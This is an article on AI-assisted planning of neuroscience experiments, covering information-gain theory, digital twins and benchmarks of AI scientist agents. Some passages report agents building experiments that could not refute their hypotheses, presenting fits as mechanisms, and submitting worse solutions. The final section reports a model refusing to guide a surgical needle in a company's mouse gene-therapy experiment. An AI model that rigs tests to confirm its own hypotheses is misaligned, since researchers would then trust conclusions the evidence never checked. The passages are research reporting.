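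The best plan needs 11 tests, one for the version and then one for each of the ten digits. A one-step planner gives each of these tests a value of zero, so it checks the answers one by one and needs about 512 tests on average. Golovin and colleagues prove that this happens with every one-step rule that uses only the probabilities of the answers, including rules that score a test by how much it would improve the final decision.

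Something similar to these artificial cases happens in real circuits. If two cell types can compensate for each other, silencing either one alone changes nothing, and neither experiment shows that the pair matters. The hearing laboratory's new mouse line has the same problem in another form, because it is useful only for a later test of the rarer cell type.

### When the best next step is nearly the best plan

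One-step selection does have a strong guarantee when measurements show diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, made this idea precise for choices that depend on earlier results. Write $\psi$ for the results so far and $\Delta(d\mid\psi)$ for the expected benefit of adding experiment $d$ to them. The problem is adaptive submodular if:

$$\Delta(d\mid\psi) \ge \Delta(d\mid\psi') \quad \text{whenever } \psi \text{ is part of } \psi'$$

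This means that an experiment never becomes more valuable as more results come in. Golovin and Krause illustrate this with sensors that each cover part of an area and sometimes fail. A new sensor adds the most coverage when there are few others, because later sensors increasingly overlap with areas already covered.

If we also assume that no experiment has a negative expected benefit, a one-step planner that picks $k$ experiments achieves on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan of $k$ experiments would achieve. If the planner can run twice as many experiments as the best plan, the guarantee rises to about 86%. Golovin and Krause also show that, under standard assumptions in computing theory, no efficient method that picks $k$ experiments can guarantee more than the 63% figure for all such problems.

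The figure of 63% is the worst case, and actual plans may do better. In Golovin and Krause's tests on temperature and traffic sensors, bounds calculated from the data showed that the one-step plans were closer to the best possible. Diminishing returns also save time, because a planner can skip recalculating the value of an experiment that already looked worse than the current best option, since that value cannot have risen. This made the selection roughly 4 to 40 times faster, which would matter when planning during a live imaging session with an animal.

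The example with X and Y breaks the condition as badly as possible, because measuring Y is worth 0 bits before X is measured and 1 bit afterwards. The repeated noisy test is consistent with the condition, since its first use gives 0.029 bits and its second slightly less. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) describes a result that agrees with both examples. Picking the test with the largest information gain is near-optimal if the tests are noisy but independent of each other once the answer is fixed, but it can do arbitrarily badly if the tests bear on the answer only through some hidden cause.

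In a medical example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor wants to choose a treatment, but the tests provide evidence about the patient's condition, and several conditions may call for the same treatment. Neuroscience questions often have this form. For example, "Does the response fade in the thalamus or the cortex?" is a question about the outcome of a whole circuit, but each experiment measures one piece of it. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that the guarantee applies just because its question has only two answers.

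When measurements don't have diminishing returns, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best plan on all such problems, even with a much larger budget. Golovin and Krause prove this under standard assumptions, using "treasure hunts" in which groups of items together encode the location of a prize but no single item reveals anything. The limit is computational, so it applies to an agent that runs for months as much as to a formula. In practice, it helps a planner to know which measurements belong together, and a neuroscientist can often supply that information.

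### Better scores and longer plans

Sometimes a planner can keep the one-step method and change the score. Golovin and colleagues draw a link between every pair of detailed hypotheses that would give different answers to the question. Each link's weight is the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. A test cuts a link when its result rules out at least one of the pair, and the planner picks the test that would cut the links with the most total weight. This score has diminishing returns even when information gain about the answer does not.

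In the small example, there are four detailed hypotheses, one for each combination of X and Y. Two make Z equal to 1 and two make it 0, so there are four links between hypotheses that disagree about Z. Measuring X rules out two hypotheses and cuts three of the links, and measuring Y then cuts the last. Chen and colleagues extended the method to noisy tests by reducing a link's weight instead of cutting it. By their score, measuring X removes three quarters of the weight at the start, and the noisy test removes one third. A planner that uses this score and considers only the next measurement picks X, then Y.

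The guarantee for the original score is loose. With 2,048 equally likely hypotheses, Golovin and colleagues can guarantee only that the planner will need no more than about 16 times as many measurements as the best policy. But in practice, a fast approximation of the score typically beat information gain and the other usual criteria when they used it to choose questions that would show which economic theory best described how a person makes risky decisions. It was fast enough to use in real time with human subjects.

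Breeding the mouse line still scores zero under the new scores, because it rules out no hypothesis and so cuts no links. X was a measurement whose value was hard to see, whereas breeding the line changes which measurements are possible. Golovin and Krause note that their theory does not directly address choices that alter the underlying system.

The hearing laboratory could get round this by listing "breed the line and silence the rarer cells" as a single experiment. Golovin and colleagues divide each test's benefit by its cost, so the planner could weigh the combined experiment's information against the months it takes. This is less accurate if the line would serve many later experiments, because all the breeding time would be counted against the first. It also works only if somebody has noticed that the two steps belong together, by which point much of the planning is already done.

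Planning several measurements ahead requires a way to avoid evaluating billions of combinations. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* does this with dynamic programming, which breaks the choice of a whole sequence into smaller problems and reuses their solutions. To keep the calculation manageable, it leaves out systems that can be observed only indirectly through noisy measurements, which excludes most recordings of neural activity.

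Another approach is to do the expensive planning beforehand, in simulation, and train a neural network to choose. The network is a policy $\pi$ that takes all the experiments and results so far and outputs the next experiment. Training adjusts it to maximise the uncertainty removed by a whole series of $T$ experiments:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[H(\Theta) - H(\Theta\mid d_1,y_1,\ldots,d_T,y_T)\big]$$

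In each round of training, a simulator draws a possible answer and produces results for whichever experiments the network picks. The network's score depends on how much uncertainty remains after the last experiment. Measuring X first can therefore earn a good score even though it reveals nothing until Y is measured. After training, the network needs only a quick calculation to choose each experiment. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites Deep Adaptive Design (Foster and colleagues, 2021) as the kind of method that makes lookahead practical.

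Such a network can choose only among the kinds of experiment that the simulator contains, and its plans are only as good as the simulated results. For example, it could learn when breeding the mouse line is worthwhile, but only if the hearing laboratory's simulator included breeding and the tests that it allows.

### Choosing images for a digital twin

Neuroscientists already have useful simulators of parts of the visual system. By 2019, Walker and colleagues had trained deep networks to serve as digital twins that predicted single neurons' responses to images with high accuracy. But a twin can predict a neuron's responses without giving a usable description of what the neuron responds to. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such descriptions in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*.

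The study used digital twins of 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey's cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. Each twin predicted its neuron's responses to 1.2 million images, and the system kept the 15 predicted to excite the neuron most. If the neuron had enough background activity to suppress, the system also kept the 15 predicted to suppress it most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model, had described the images in detail, and it used the descriptions to write a short hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. To test the hypothesis, the system generated new images from it, adjusted their position, size and angle, and ran them through the twin.

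| Area and type of hypothesis | Extreme that the images had to reach | Neurons, images from the hypothesis | Neurons, random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Top 5% of responses | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The random images went through the same adjustments, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the content of the hypotheses. The weak result for suppression in V1 may mean that words describe such fine visual detail poorly. The system also rediscovered that V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Neuroscientists had known this for decades, so it is a useful check that the method works.

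However, these responses are all predicted. The same twin selected the images behind each hypothesis and then evaluated the new ones, so an error in the twin could go unnoticed in both steps. The system also wrote each hypothesis once and did not revise it after the test. The obvious next step is to show the generated images to monkeys.

The system looked for images that produced strong responses, not for the most informative images. This is a sensible way to describe a neuron but a weak way to decide between two descriptions. One V4 neuron responded to round, glossy, eye-like shapes. Pictures of eyes cannot show whether it responds to eyes in particular or to anything round and shiny, because both hypotheses predict a strong response. A picture of a wet pebble would be a better test, because only the second hypothesis predicts a strong response to it. A planner could use the twin to search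 for images for which rival hypotheses predict different responses.

### When software writes the hypotheses

Éltető and colleagues built ATLAS to look for this kind of disagreement. The system is meant to infer how an unknown learner makes decisions in a bandit task, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and either gets a reward or does not. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such tasks to study how people and animals learn from reward.

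ATLAS uses small neural networks as its hypotheses and has no language model. A penalty on complexity limits the networks to few internal variables with few connections, so that a person can read their structure as a diagram. In each cycle, ATLAS trains a varied set of these networks on all the data so far. It then designs an experiment for which their predictions differ, runs it and adds the result to the data. Each experiment is a table of ones and zeros that sets which option would give a reward on each trial.

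To score a design, ATLAS has each network play through it and asks how well the other networks would have predicted its choices. With $K$ networks, the score is:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(D) \approx \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\left(\ell_{ii}-\ell_{ij}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the design, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log-likelihood that network $j$ assigns to network $i$'s choices. It is higher when $j$ predicts those choices better. The score is large when each network predicts its own behaviour well and the others' badly. ATLAS starts from a random table, flips entries one at a time and keeps each flip that raises the score. It repeats this search from 128 starting points.

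The resulting designs look unlike most human ones. In one test, ATLAS designed an experiment to tell apart two learners that differed only in how fast they learned. The experiment rewarded one option for a while, then both, then the other, and so on back to the first, with one reward missing at a particular moment. The two learners would react to the missing reward at different speeds, so it appeared in all ten runs, even though it looked like a mistake.

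In their main test, Éltető and colleagues used two simulated learners whose true structure they knew. One, a Q-learner, keeps a running estimate of each option's value. The other, an actor-critic, keeps its preferences separate from its estimate of how well it is doing. They ran ATLAS eight times on each learner and compared it with random rewards and a standard procedure in which the chance of reward drifts gradually.

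| Method | Experiments needed to recover the Q-learner's structure in every run | Experiments needed for the actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 100 | 100 |
| Random rewards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard drifting rewards | 1,000 | Never achieved |

ATLAS achieved this impressive reduction with one-step selection, which suggests that lookahead may be unnecessary for many problems at this level, where every experiment is of the same kind and none has to be built first. The test favored ATLAS, though, because earlier work had already used both learners to try out this type of network, so the true answer was almost certainly among the structures that ATLAS could express. The drifting rewards were also a fixed procedure, whereas a human expert would have changed the design after seeing some results. Éltető and colleagues have not yet tried the system on a living animal. They retrain all the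 networks in every cycle, which is the slowest step, so the current version of ATLAS would be better suited to choosing experiments between sessions than between trials.

In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) have language models write the hypotheses instead. A smaller model proposes many candidate mechanisms, the system groups them into families, and a larger model turns them into a working set. The models also suggest where to look for informative experiments. While confidence in the leading hypothesis is low, the system picks experiments for which the candidates predict different results. Once confidence passes a threshold, it picks experiments that refine the leading hypothesis. After each result, it refits the candidates and drops the unstable ones.

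Kabra and colleagues contrast this approach with Bayesian methods, which they describe as reducing uncertainty instead of separating explicit mechanisms. The two are more similar than this description suggests, because the ATLAS score uses disagreement between hypotheses to approximate expected information gain. The language model adds a way to propose mechanisms that nobody listed in advance. Combining the language model with the score also fills the gap in Co-Scientist, because a calculation determines how well an experiment would distinguish the proposed mechanisms.

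The system had to discover hidden rules in three sets of simulated problems, with a limited number of experiments for each. On NewtonBench, which alters the laws of physics so that a model cannot answer from memory, it found the correct formula in 67.6% of cases. It solved 20 of 57 problems (35.1%) about the speed of enzyme reactions. The third set, which is the closest to neuroscience, contains 45 networks of genes that switch each other on and off. The system had to perturb these networks and work out which genes affect which. It recovered the whole network correctly in 14 of the 45 cases (31.1%).

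Kabra and colleagues report that the system needed between a fifth and a half as many experiments as its strongest competitors. It still left most of the enzyme and gene problems unsolved, and real tissue is messier than a simulation. But they used GPT-4o-mini and small versions of the open model Qwen 3, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. A stronger model might well propose better mechanisms, although these results don't measure how much that would help.

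### What people still have to supply

All these methods depend on the hypotheses including the truth, or something close to it. Éltető and colleagues quote a review by Rainforth and colleagues: "experiment design is only ever as good as the underlying model." They also cite studies by Musslick and colleagues and by Dubova and colleagues in which random experiments did better than carefully selected ones. A planner with a wrong model collects data in a narrow region that seems informative only because of the error.

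The hearing laboratory could easily run into this problem. Suppose the response fades in the brainstem, which processes sound before the thalamus does. A recording from the thalamus would show a weak signal, and under the laboratory's model, this would be strong evidence that the thalamus is the cause. The program would then choose more experiments to distinguish the thalamus from the cortex, and its confidence could approach certainty without anyone having considered the brainstem. Planning more steps ahead would not help, because the extra steps would use the same list of causes. Using some sessions for random stimuli, or for experiments that the planner ranks low, would give the laboratory a better chance of noticing the error.

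A language model can suggest adding the brainstem to the list of hypotheses, and LLM-AutoSciLab shows that software can keep adding its own. Listing the possible experiments is harder to automate in a real laboratory. In the simulated tests, the options were supplied with the problem, as a table of rewards, a set of reaction conditions or a collection of genes to perturb. Someone in the hearing laboratory has to know that the new mouse line is feasible, how long it would take, how reliable the later test would be and how many animals would be needed. These estimates can be rough, but the formula cannot be used without them. When the choice is between questions or whole research programmes, many of the options do not exist until people think of them.

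Lookahead does not by itself add to a planner's affordances. In the example with X and Y, both the one-step and two-step planners only print the name of a measurement. The two-step planner, which chooses better, does more arithmetic first. A network trained on long series of experiments can likewise wait for a person to type in the latest result before it suggests the next step. It is harder to say whether a planner would need its own goals if it had to invent its own menu over months.

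## How well do AI agents plan neuroscience experiments today?

An agent's choice of experiments on a real brain is hard to grade because nobody knows what the experiments should find. With a simulated brain, evaluators can look up which neurons produce a behaviour and check whether the agent found them. *Can AI Scientists Discover Neural Mechanisms?* describes a 2026 pilot benchmark that does this with a model of the whole fruit-fly brain. The benchmark also limits the number of experiments, so an agent that chooses badly may use them all before it finds the mechanism.

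### A simulated fly with a known answer

In each of six tasks, the agent starts with a compressed summary of neural activity and behaviour. It picks an intervention from those the simulator offers, sees the result and updates its hypothesis. When its budget runs out, it names the mechanism and predicts the outcome of a case it has not seen. The prediction makes it harder for the agent to succeed if it names the right neurons but gets their roles wrong.

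The main score, Node F1, compares the neurons that the agent names with those that make up the mechanism:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the neurons named by the agent that belong to the mechanism, and $R$ is the share of the mechanism's neurons that the agent named. Suppose four neurons control grooming, and the agent names three of them plus one that plays no part. $P$ and $R are both 0.75, so the score is 0.75. If it names only two neurons and both are right, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. An agent scores 1 only if it names every neuron in the mechanism and no others.

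The table gives average scores on the feeding and grooming tasks. The one-shot version, a stand-in for GPT-5.4, gives a single answer and never updates it.

| Version of the agent | 2 experiments | 4 experiments | 6 experiments | 8 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.856 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Memory only | 0.789 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| No memory | 0.578 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
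| One-shot | 0.532 (no cycle of experiments) | | | |

With six experiments, remembering earlier results improves the agent's performance by 0.23, and planning improves it by another 0.10. Without planning, the agent doesn't benefit from experiments after the fourth, perhaps because it keeps choosing ones that provide little information. Neither improvement requires much agency, since a person could supply the earlier results and the plan covers at most eight experiments.

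Another test replaced the names in the simulation with anonymous labels. The planning agent scored 1.000 with and without the real names, but the one-shot version dropped from 1.000 to 0.532 without them, most likely because it had recalled the circuits from published papers. Recall is useful in a laboratory, but it does not help with a circuit nobody has described, so any benchmark that keeps the real names could make a planner look much better than it is.

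The result is encouraging but very limited. *Can AI Scientists Discover Neural Mechanisms?* presents the work as a pilot rather than a definitive ranking. The planning agent reaches the maximum score after six experiments, so these two tasks cannot show whether a better planner would perform better. The agent also chooses from a fixed list of interventions, and the simulator returns each result without using up an animal, so the agent never has to decide whether to spend months on something like the hearing laboratory's new mouse line.

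### Making sense of the last experiment

Outside a simulator, an agent has to work out what one experiment showed before it can choose the next. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Cornell University and the Janelia Research Campus in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, using videos of flies from optogenetics experiments. The agents ultimately had to determine, for each of ten genetic lines, whether controlling neurons with light changed how long walking flies kept each leg on the ground compared with a control group.

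An agent has to write software for seven stages of analysis to get from video to answer, and some stages take an expert months to build. Horstmann and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in two coding frameworks, and ran three trials of every stage. An agent passed if its solution matched the scientists' own, or correct labels where these existed, closely enough for a specialist to trust it.

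| Stage | Result when agents did it separately |
|---|---|
| Track the body of each fly through the video | No passes |
| Put the tracks into common coordinates | Reliable for three of the four agents |
| Locate 21 points on each fly's body | Reliable for three of the four agents |
| Calculate features of behaviour | Nearly all trials passed |
| Detect when a fly is walking forwards | Nearly all trials passed |
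| Divide leg movements into swing and stance | Only one agent, using Opus 4.6, ever passed |
| Compare the lines statistically | Both agents using Opus 4.6 solved it |

This is a good record for tasks that average about ten times as much code as those in the nearest comparable benchmark. Some of the agents' solutions for locating body points were as good as the scientists' or better. While preparing the tasks, Horstmann and colleagues also found bugs in the scientists' code that had survived peer review.

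But no agent passed the final statistical comparison when it had to do the whole pipeline, even with detailed instructions for every stage. Over 12 such trials, the agents detected only 1 of 48 significant effects. When Horstmann and colleagues gave them correct results from all the earlier stages, Claude Code passed the final comparison in two of three trials and Codex in one of three, so errors earlier in the pipeline explain much of the failure. The agents also did worse in the full pipeline on some stages that did not depend on earlier ones. For example, they trained simpler models than when they worked on the same stage separately, and nearly half of the models they submitted for two of the stages broke the required format.

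The agents did worst when they weren't given a measure of success. When locating body points, they had labelled examples and a numerical target. In every trial with more than one attempt, they improved on their first, and in nine of 11 they submitted their best. When tracking whole bodies, they had to devise their own measure. In six of eight trials, they submitted a solution worse than an earlier attempt, and in four of those it was worse than the first. The agents looked at images of their output, as a scientist would, but often missed obvious errors or explained them away. In one submitted solution, all the correct detections were visibly offset from the flies.

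None of this tests whether agents can choose experiments, because people had already chosen the flies, the light and the question. But if an agent choosing its own experiments analysed the data this badly, it would conclude that almost none of the ten lines affected walking, and would probably move on from the neurons it should study next. Choosing an experiment is also more like body tracking than locating body points, because a laboratory has no labelled set of good experiments to check against. Expected information gain provides a criterion, but only after someone has listed the possible answers and experiments.

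Agents can also plan badly because they misjudge time. In four cases, an agent stopped a training run after mistaking total processor time for elapsed time, which made the run seem 13 to 42 times longer than it was. A similar mistake about breeding mice could lead an agent to abandon a line just before it became useful. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well solve more of the stages.

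### Predicting results and choosing experiments

An agent might plan experiments well if it could predict their results. In BrainBench, a 2024 test, a model is given two versions of a neuroscience study's findings and has to pick the real one. Technology Networks' *How AI Tools Are Shaping the Future of Neuroscience* reports that language models did better than human experts. BrainGPT, a model with extra training on neuroscience papers, reached 86% accuracy. Xiaoliang Luo, one of BrainBench's creators, hoped that systems built on BrainGPT could suggest which experiments were most promising, but BrainBench did not test this.

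Another way to write expected information gain shows why the two abilities differ:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = H(Y\mid d) - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,H(Y\mid\theta,d)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the result $Y$ of experiment $d$. The second is the uncertainty about $Y$ that would remain if the researchers already knew the correct explanation $\theta$. In the hearing laboratory, a recording from the thalamus is equally likely to favor either explanation, so the first term is 1 bit. The recording is wrong 10% of the time, so the second term is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits, as before.

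If everyone can predict an experiment's result, there is little to learn from running it. But an unpredictable experiment may also be useless if every explanation predicts the same mixture of results, as with a coin toss. A planner needs to find experiments for which the explanations predict different results. A model that is good at BrainBench could help by estimating how likely each result is under each explanation, provided its estimates are well calibrated. But BrainBench measured only whether models could recognise the result that researchers had reported.

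*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested prediction and understanding separately in much newer models. The benchmark has 26 research problems that scientists have only partly solved, including ten in neuroscience. For the neuroscience problems, agents experiment on either a simulator of the *C. elegans* nervous system or a model that predicts how human brains respond to sights, sounds and language. They choose their own experiments for up to four hours, then submit an explanation and a program that makes predictions from it.

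Predictive accuracy measures how well the program predicts new data. The insight score is the share of expert-written questions that the proposed mechanism can answer, according to two AI judges. The judges also check whether the mechanism contradicts basic assumptions of the field.

| Who proposed the mechanisms | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Problems with a basic contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
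| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

These figures cover all six fields in the benchmark, and both scores were relatively low in neuroscience. When two agents worked on the same problem, the one that predicted better had the lower insight score in about 40% of comparisons, so predictive accuracy is a poor guide to which agent has understood more.

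The gap between people and AI is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because some of the questions came from discoveries human scientists had already made, and those scientists had spent much longer than four hours on the problems. But experts who read some of the submissions thought the AI judges had been too generous.

Another comparison is more relevant to planning. In the main test, the judges could run extra simulations to see what followed from the mechanism an agent proposed. When Geng and colleagues counted only insights that the agent had stated and tested with an experiment designed for that purpose, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Stricter judging accounts for some of the drop, but the agent had clearly left many consequences of its ideas untested.

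In the logs from the worm problems, two agents handled an unclear task very differently. The problem concerned how worms navigate by smell, and neither agent knew which cells' activity should count as steering. Fable 5.1 chose some cells, recorded that the choice was its own and built a mechanism around them. GPT-6 Astra reported that it lacked the necessary definitions and asked for clarification, but the benchmark provided nobody to answer, and Astra submitted no working mechanism. Geng and colleagues count both as failures because neither agent tested the behaviour in question. In a laboratory, though, Astra's response could well be more useful, since a short conversation might fix the problem.

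On another problem, about how worms zigzag towards food, neither agent simulated the worm's moving body. Fable 5.1 noted that the simulation took 25 seconds of computing per simulated millisecond. At that rate, its entire four hours would have produced about 0.6 seconds of movement. Skipping the simulation was reasonable, but without it the agent could not show that its mechanism would make a worm zigzag.

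Geng and colleagues also tried giving Fable 5.1 more guidance on one worm problem. The part of its overall score that came from insights rose by 10 percentage points when they told it that a good mechanism should open up new research, and by 32.5 points when they gave it the experts' questions. The agent could evidently do much more useful work once it knew what to look for. But as Geng and colleagues point out, scientists who have just seen something puzzling do not yet have those questions.

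### When people choose the question and the score

A laboratory can turn this dependence on guidance into a working method. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* describes how one laboratory used a language model to study V1 in mice. The laboratory asked the model to find a better equation for a tuning curve, which describes how strongly a neuron responds to lines at different angles. Standard equations fitted single neurons fairly well, but they predicted that the population's activity would vary in fewer independent ways than it does.

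The scientists wrote a fixed program that scored any proposed equation by how well it fitted their recordings. The language model then repeatedly tried to improve on earlier equations, using their scores and plots of their errors. It tried a few hundred in 45 minutes, at a cost of $8.25. The main change in the best one was to replace the exponent 2 in the usual bell curve with an adjustable number $p$:

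$$e^{-(|x|/w)^2} \quad\longrightarrow\quad e^{-(|x|/w)^p}$$

Here $x$ is the difference between the line's angle and the neuron's preferred angle, and $w$ sets the width of the curve. If $p$ is below 1, the curve has a sharp peak instead of a smooth one. The equation fit single neurons only modestly better, but its prediction for the whole population matched the data almost perfectly. The scientists already knew from the mathematics that such a code needs sharp peaks, but they had not given the model this information and had not thought of the equation themselves.

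The laboratory's members describe the model as a fast and persistent collaborator, but not an outstandingly creative one. People chose the question, the data and the score, and they recognised why the answer mattered. The new tuning curve came from improving a fit, and people then worked out mathematically why it produced the right population code. In EurekaBench, an agent also improved a fit, adjusting the strength of simulated connections until the worm's response matched the target, but it then presented the fit as a mechanism.

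Software can also choose a series of experiments under this arrangement. *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* describes how researchers used Claude Code to tune a network that recovers the parameters of a fly's visual circuit from its activity. The network had about 20 interacting settings, too many to try every combination. The agent summarised earlier runs, wrote down a hypothesis about what to change and then started the next run. People had already defined success as accurate recovery that stayed consistent when the network started from different random values.

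Lad and colleagues suggest that agents could do similar work on a digital twin, generating and revising hypotheses before anyone runs a biological experiment. They think the most defensible plan for now is to have the software produce a short list of testable hypotheses and let researchers judge what counts as a discovery.

### Six days on an open question

There is less evidence about agents that have to decide what would answer a question. The most detailed test comes from machine learning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked members of the original research teams to grade the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model expects.

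Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for computing. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. But the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Many of the problems came from how the agents tested their ideas. They started with the most ambitious hypotheses and dropped them after quick tests on small datasets, some of which they had made up by hand. The agent studying personas had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen,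 who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Feedback did not fix these problems. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which caught many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Time and money were therefore not the main limit, and a longer run would probably not have helped much unless the agents had also become better at recognising a weak experiment.

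The mistake would be more serious in neuroscience, where experiments are harder to repeat. Suppose the hearing laboratory silenced the right type of cell in three mice but saw no clear effect because the measurements were noisy. An agent that treated this result as a refutation would reject the correct hypothesis.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approaches and might have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but think the papers were bad enough that the verdict still holds. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different framework produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, though sometimes too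 soon.

### Experiments that could not prove the agent wrong

Critics in 2026 often say that agents try to support their hypotheses instead of trying to refute them. An experiment can refute a hypothesis only if the hypothesis rules out some possible result.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents make an old problem worse. An agent can analyse the same dataset in endless plausible ways, but readers see only the analyses that support the final claim, not the tests that went unpublished or were never run. When a claim rests on data analysis without a new experiment, Fa and Culjak want agents to spend their effort mainly on looking for ways the claim could fail. This standard is sensible, but the paper argues for it without measuring how often agents fall short.

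In one EurekaBench log, for example, Fable 5.1 was studying how learning changes a worm's response to a smell. It allowed its model to raise the threshold at which a sensory cell responds, but not to lower it, because a lower threshold made the simulated cell fire repeatedly when it should not. With this restriction, the fit could never show that learning lowers the threshold, whatever the data were.

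*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest measurements, covering more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs, and in 26% they revised a belief because it had been refuted. These numbers are worrying, but they measure how agents respond to evidence more than whether they choose tests that could prove their hypotheses wrong. The 26% is also hard to interpret because an agent whose hypothesis passed every test had no refutation to respond to.

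*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale. An agent that could plan always followed a hypothesis with a test, but it did not once state how strongly it believed the hypothesis and then update that belief. An agent might change its mind without writing this down, but a scientist who has to approve the next experiment needs to know what the agent now believes and why.

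*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how language models are trained. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, so training data contain few examples of scientists abandoning an idea. Later training favours answers that human raters find familiar. Bisht and colleagues argue that both effects push models towards the consensus, and that a model therefore will not reliably work out what the evidence would look like if its hypothesis were wrong.

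One study asked 12 models from four providers to propose new hypotheses based on 102 papers, about half of them from PLOS Biology. For the biology papers, the average similarity was 0.76 between answers from the same model and 0.69 between answers from different providers' models. Ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.6 distinct hypotheses, and taking one answer from each of ten models raised this only to 3.1. Some overlap is unavoidable because every answer has to extend the same paper. Still, a laboratory that asks a second model for a rival explanation may get much less variety than it expects.

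Bisht and colleagues accept that human scientists also cling to favourite ideas, but they compare AI with science as a whole, in which rivals criticise and repeat each other's work. Models with similar reasoning are less likely to catch one another's mistakes. This is a good reason to keep people involved in choosing experiments, preferably people who disagree with each other.

The critics' further claim that larger models and better software will not close the gap is less well supported. They cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the choice of model explained 41.4% of the variation in success and the software around it explained only 1.5%. This is evidence against relying on better software, but better models could still help. On EurekaBench, insight scores rose from 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 36.2% for Opus 5 and 42.4% for Fable 5.1. The newer models are still far behind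 the human scientists, but they are improving at something close to what the critics say is missing.

Other researchers have responded by building the missing steps into the software. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* proposes a protocol in which the agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis when proposing it and again after seeing the evidence. In *EvoSCM* (2026), agents write hypotheses as causal models that a computer can run, and change a model's structure when its predictions fail. Both approaches complement LLM-AutoSciLab, which already picks experiments that distinguish between rival mechanisms. Bisht and colleagues want a lasting record of an agent's beliefs and a planner that uses expected information gain to choose the next experiment. If the record were kept outside the agent, people could read and correct it.

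There is little evidence yet that these methods work when something outside the software checks their results. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems, mostly for computational research. Nine ran a closed loop, but seven of those loops were mechanical re-runs. Only one system, CAMEO, had an external check on its results inside the loop, and it dates from 2020 and does not use a language model.

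## What changes when the AI also runs the experiment?

Connecting an agent to a real experiment gives it an outside check, because the results come from the experiment rather than the agent. In October 2026, Exin Therapeutics, a biotechnology company in San Francisco, let an agent choose a gene therapy for a mouse with epilepsy and inject it into the animal's brain. A gene therapy puts genetic material into cells to change how they work. Gabriel Ocana-Santero, the company's chief executive, says he knows of no earlier case in which an agent chose a treatment and a brain target and then delivered the treatment to a living mammal.

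Nearly everything public about the experiment comes from Ocana-Santero, who described it in a thread on X and spoke to Wired. By early November, the company had released no data on whether the mouse was having fewer seizures. News reports differ on which model refused at what point and how the team fixed a fault during the operation.

### The operation on the mouse

Exin gave the agent a spreadsheet of 19 candidate gene therapies, a set of cameras and control of a motorised surgical rig that moves a needle to chosen coordinates in the brain. Its only instruction was to reduce the mouse's seizures, according to Infobae's *Un agente de IA eligió una terapia y la inyectó* (2026).

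The company first tried Claude Opus 5.5, the most capable of the three Anthropic models it used. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* reports that the model refused as soon as it detected a biological experiment. But *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר*, from the Israeli news site ynet, relays Wired's account that the model planned the experiment and refused only when it had to guide the needle.

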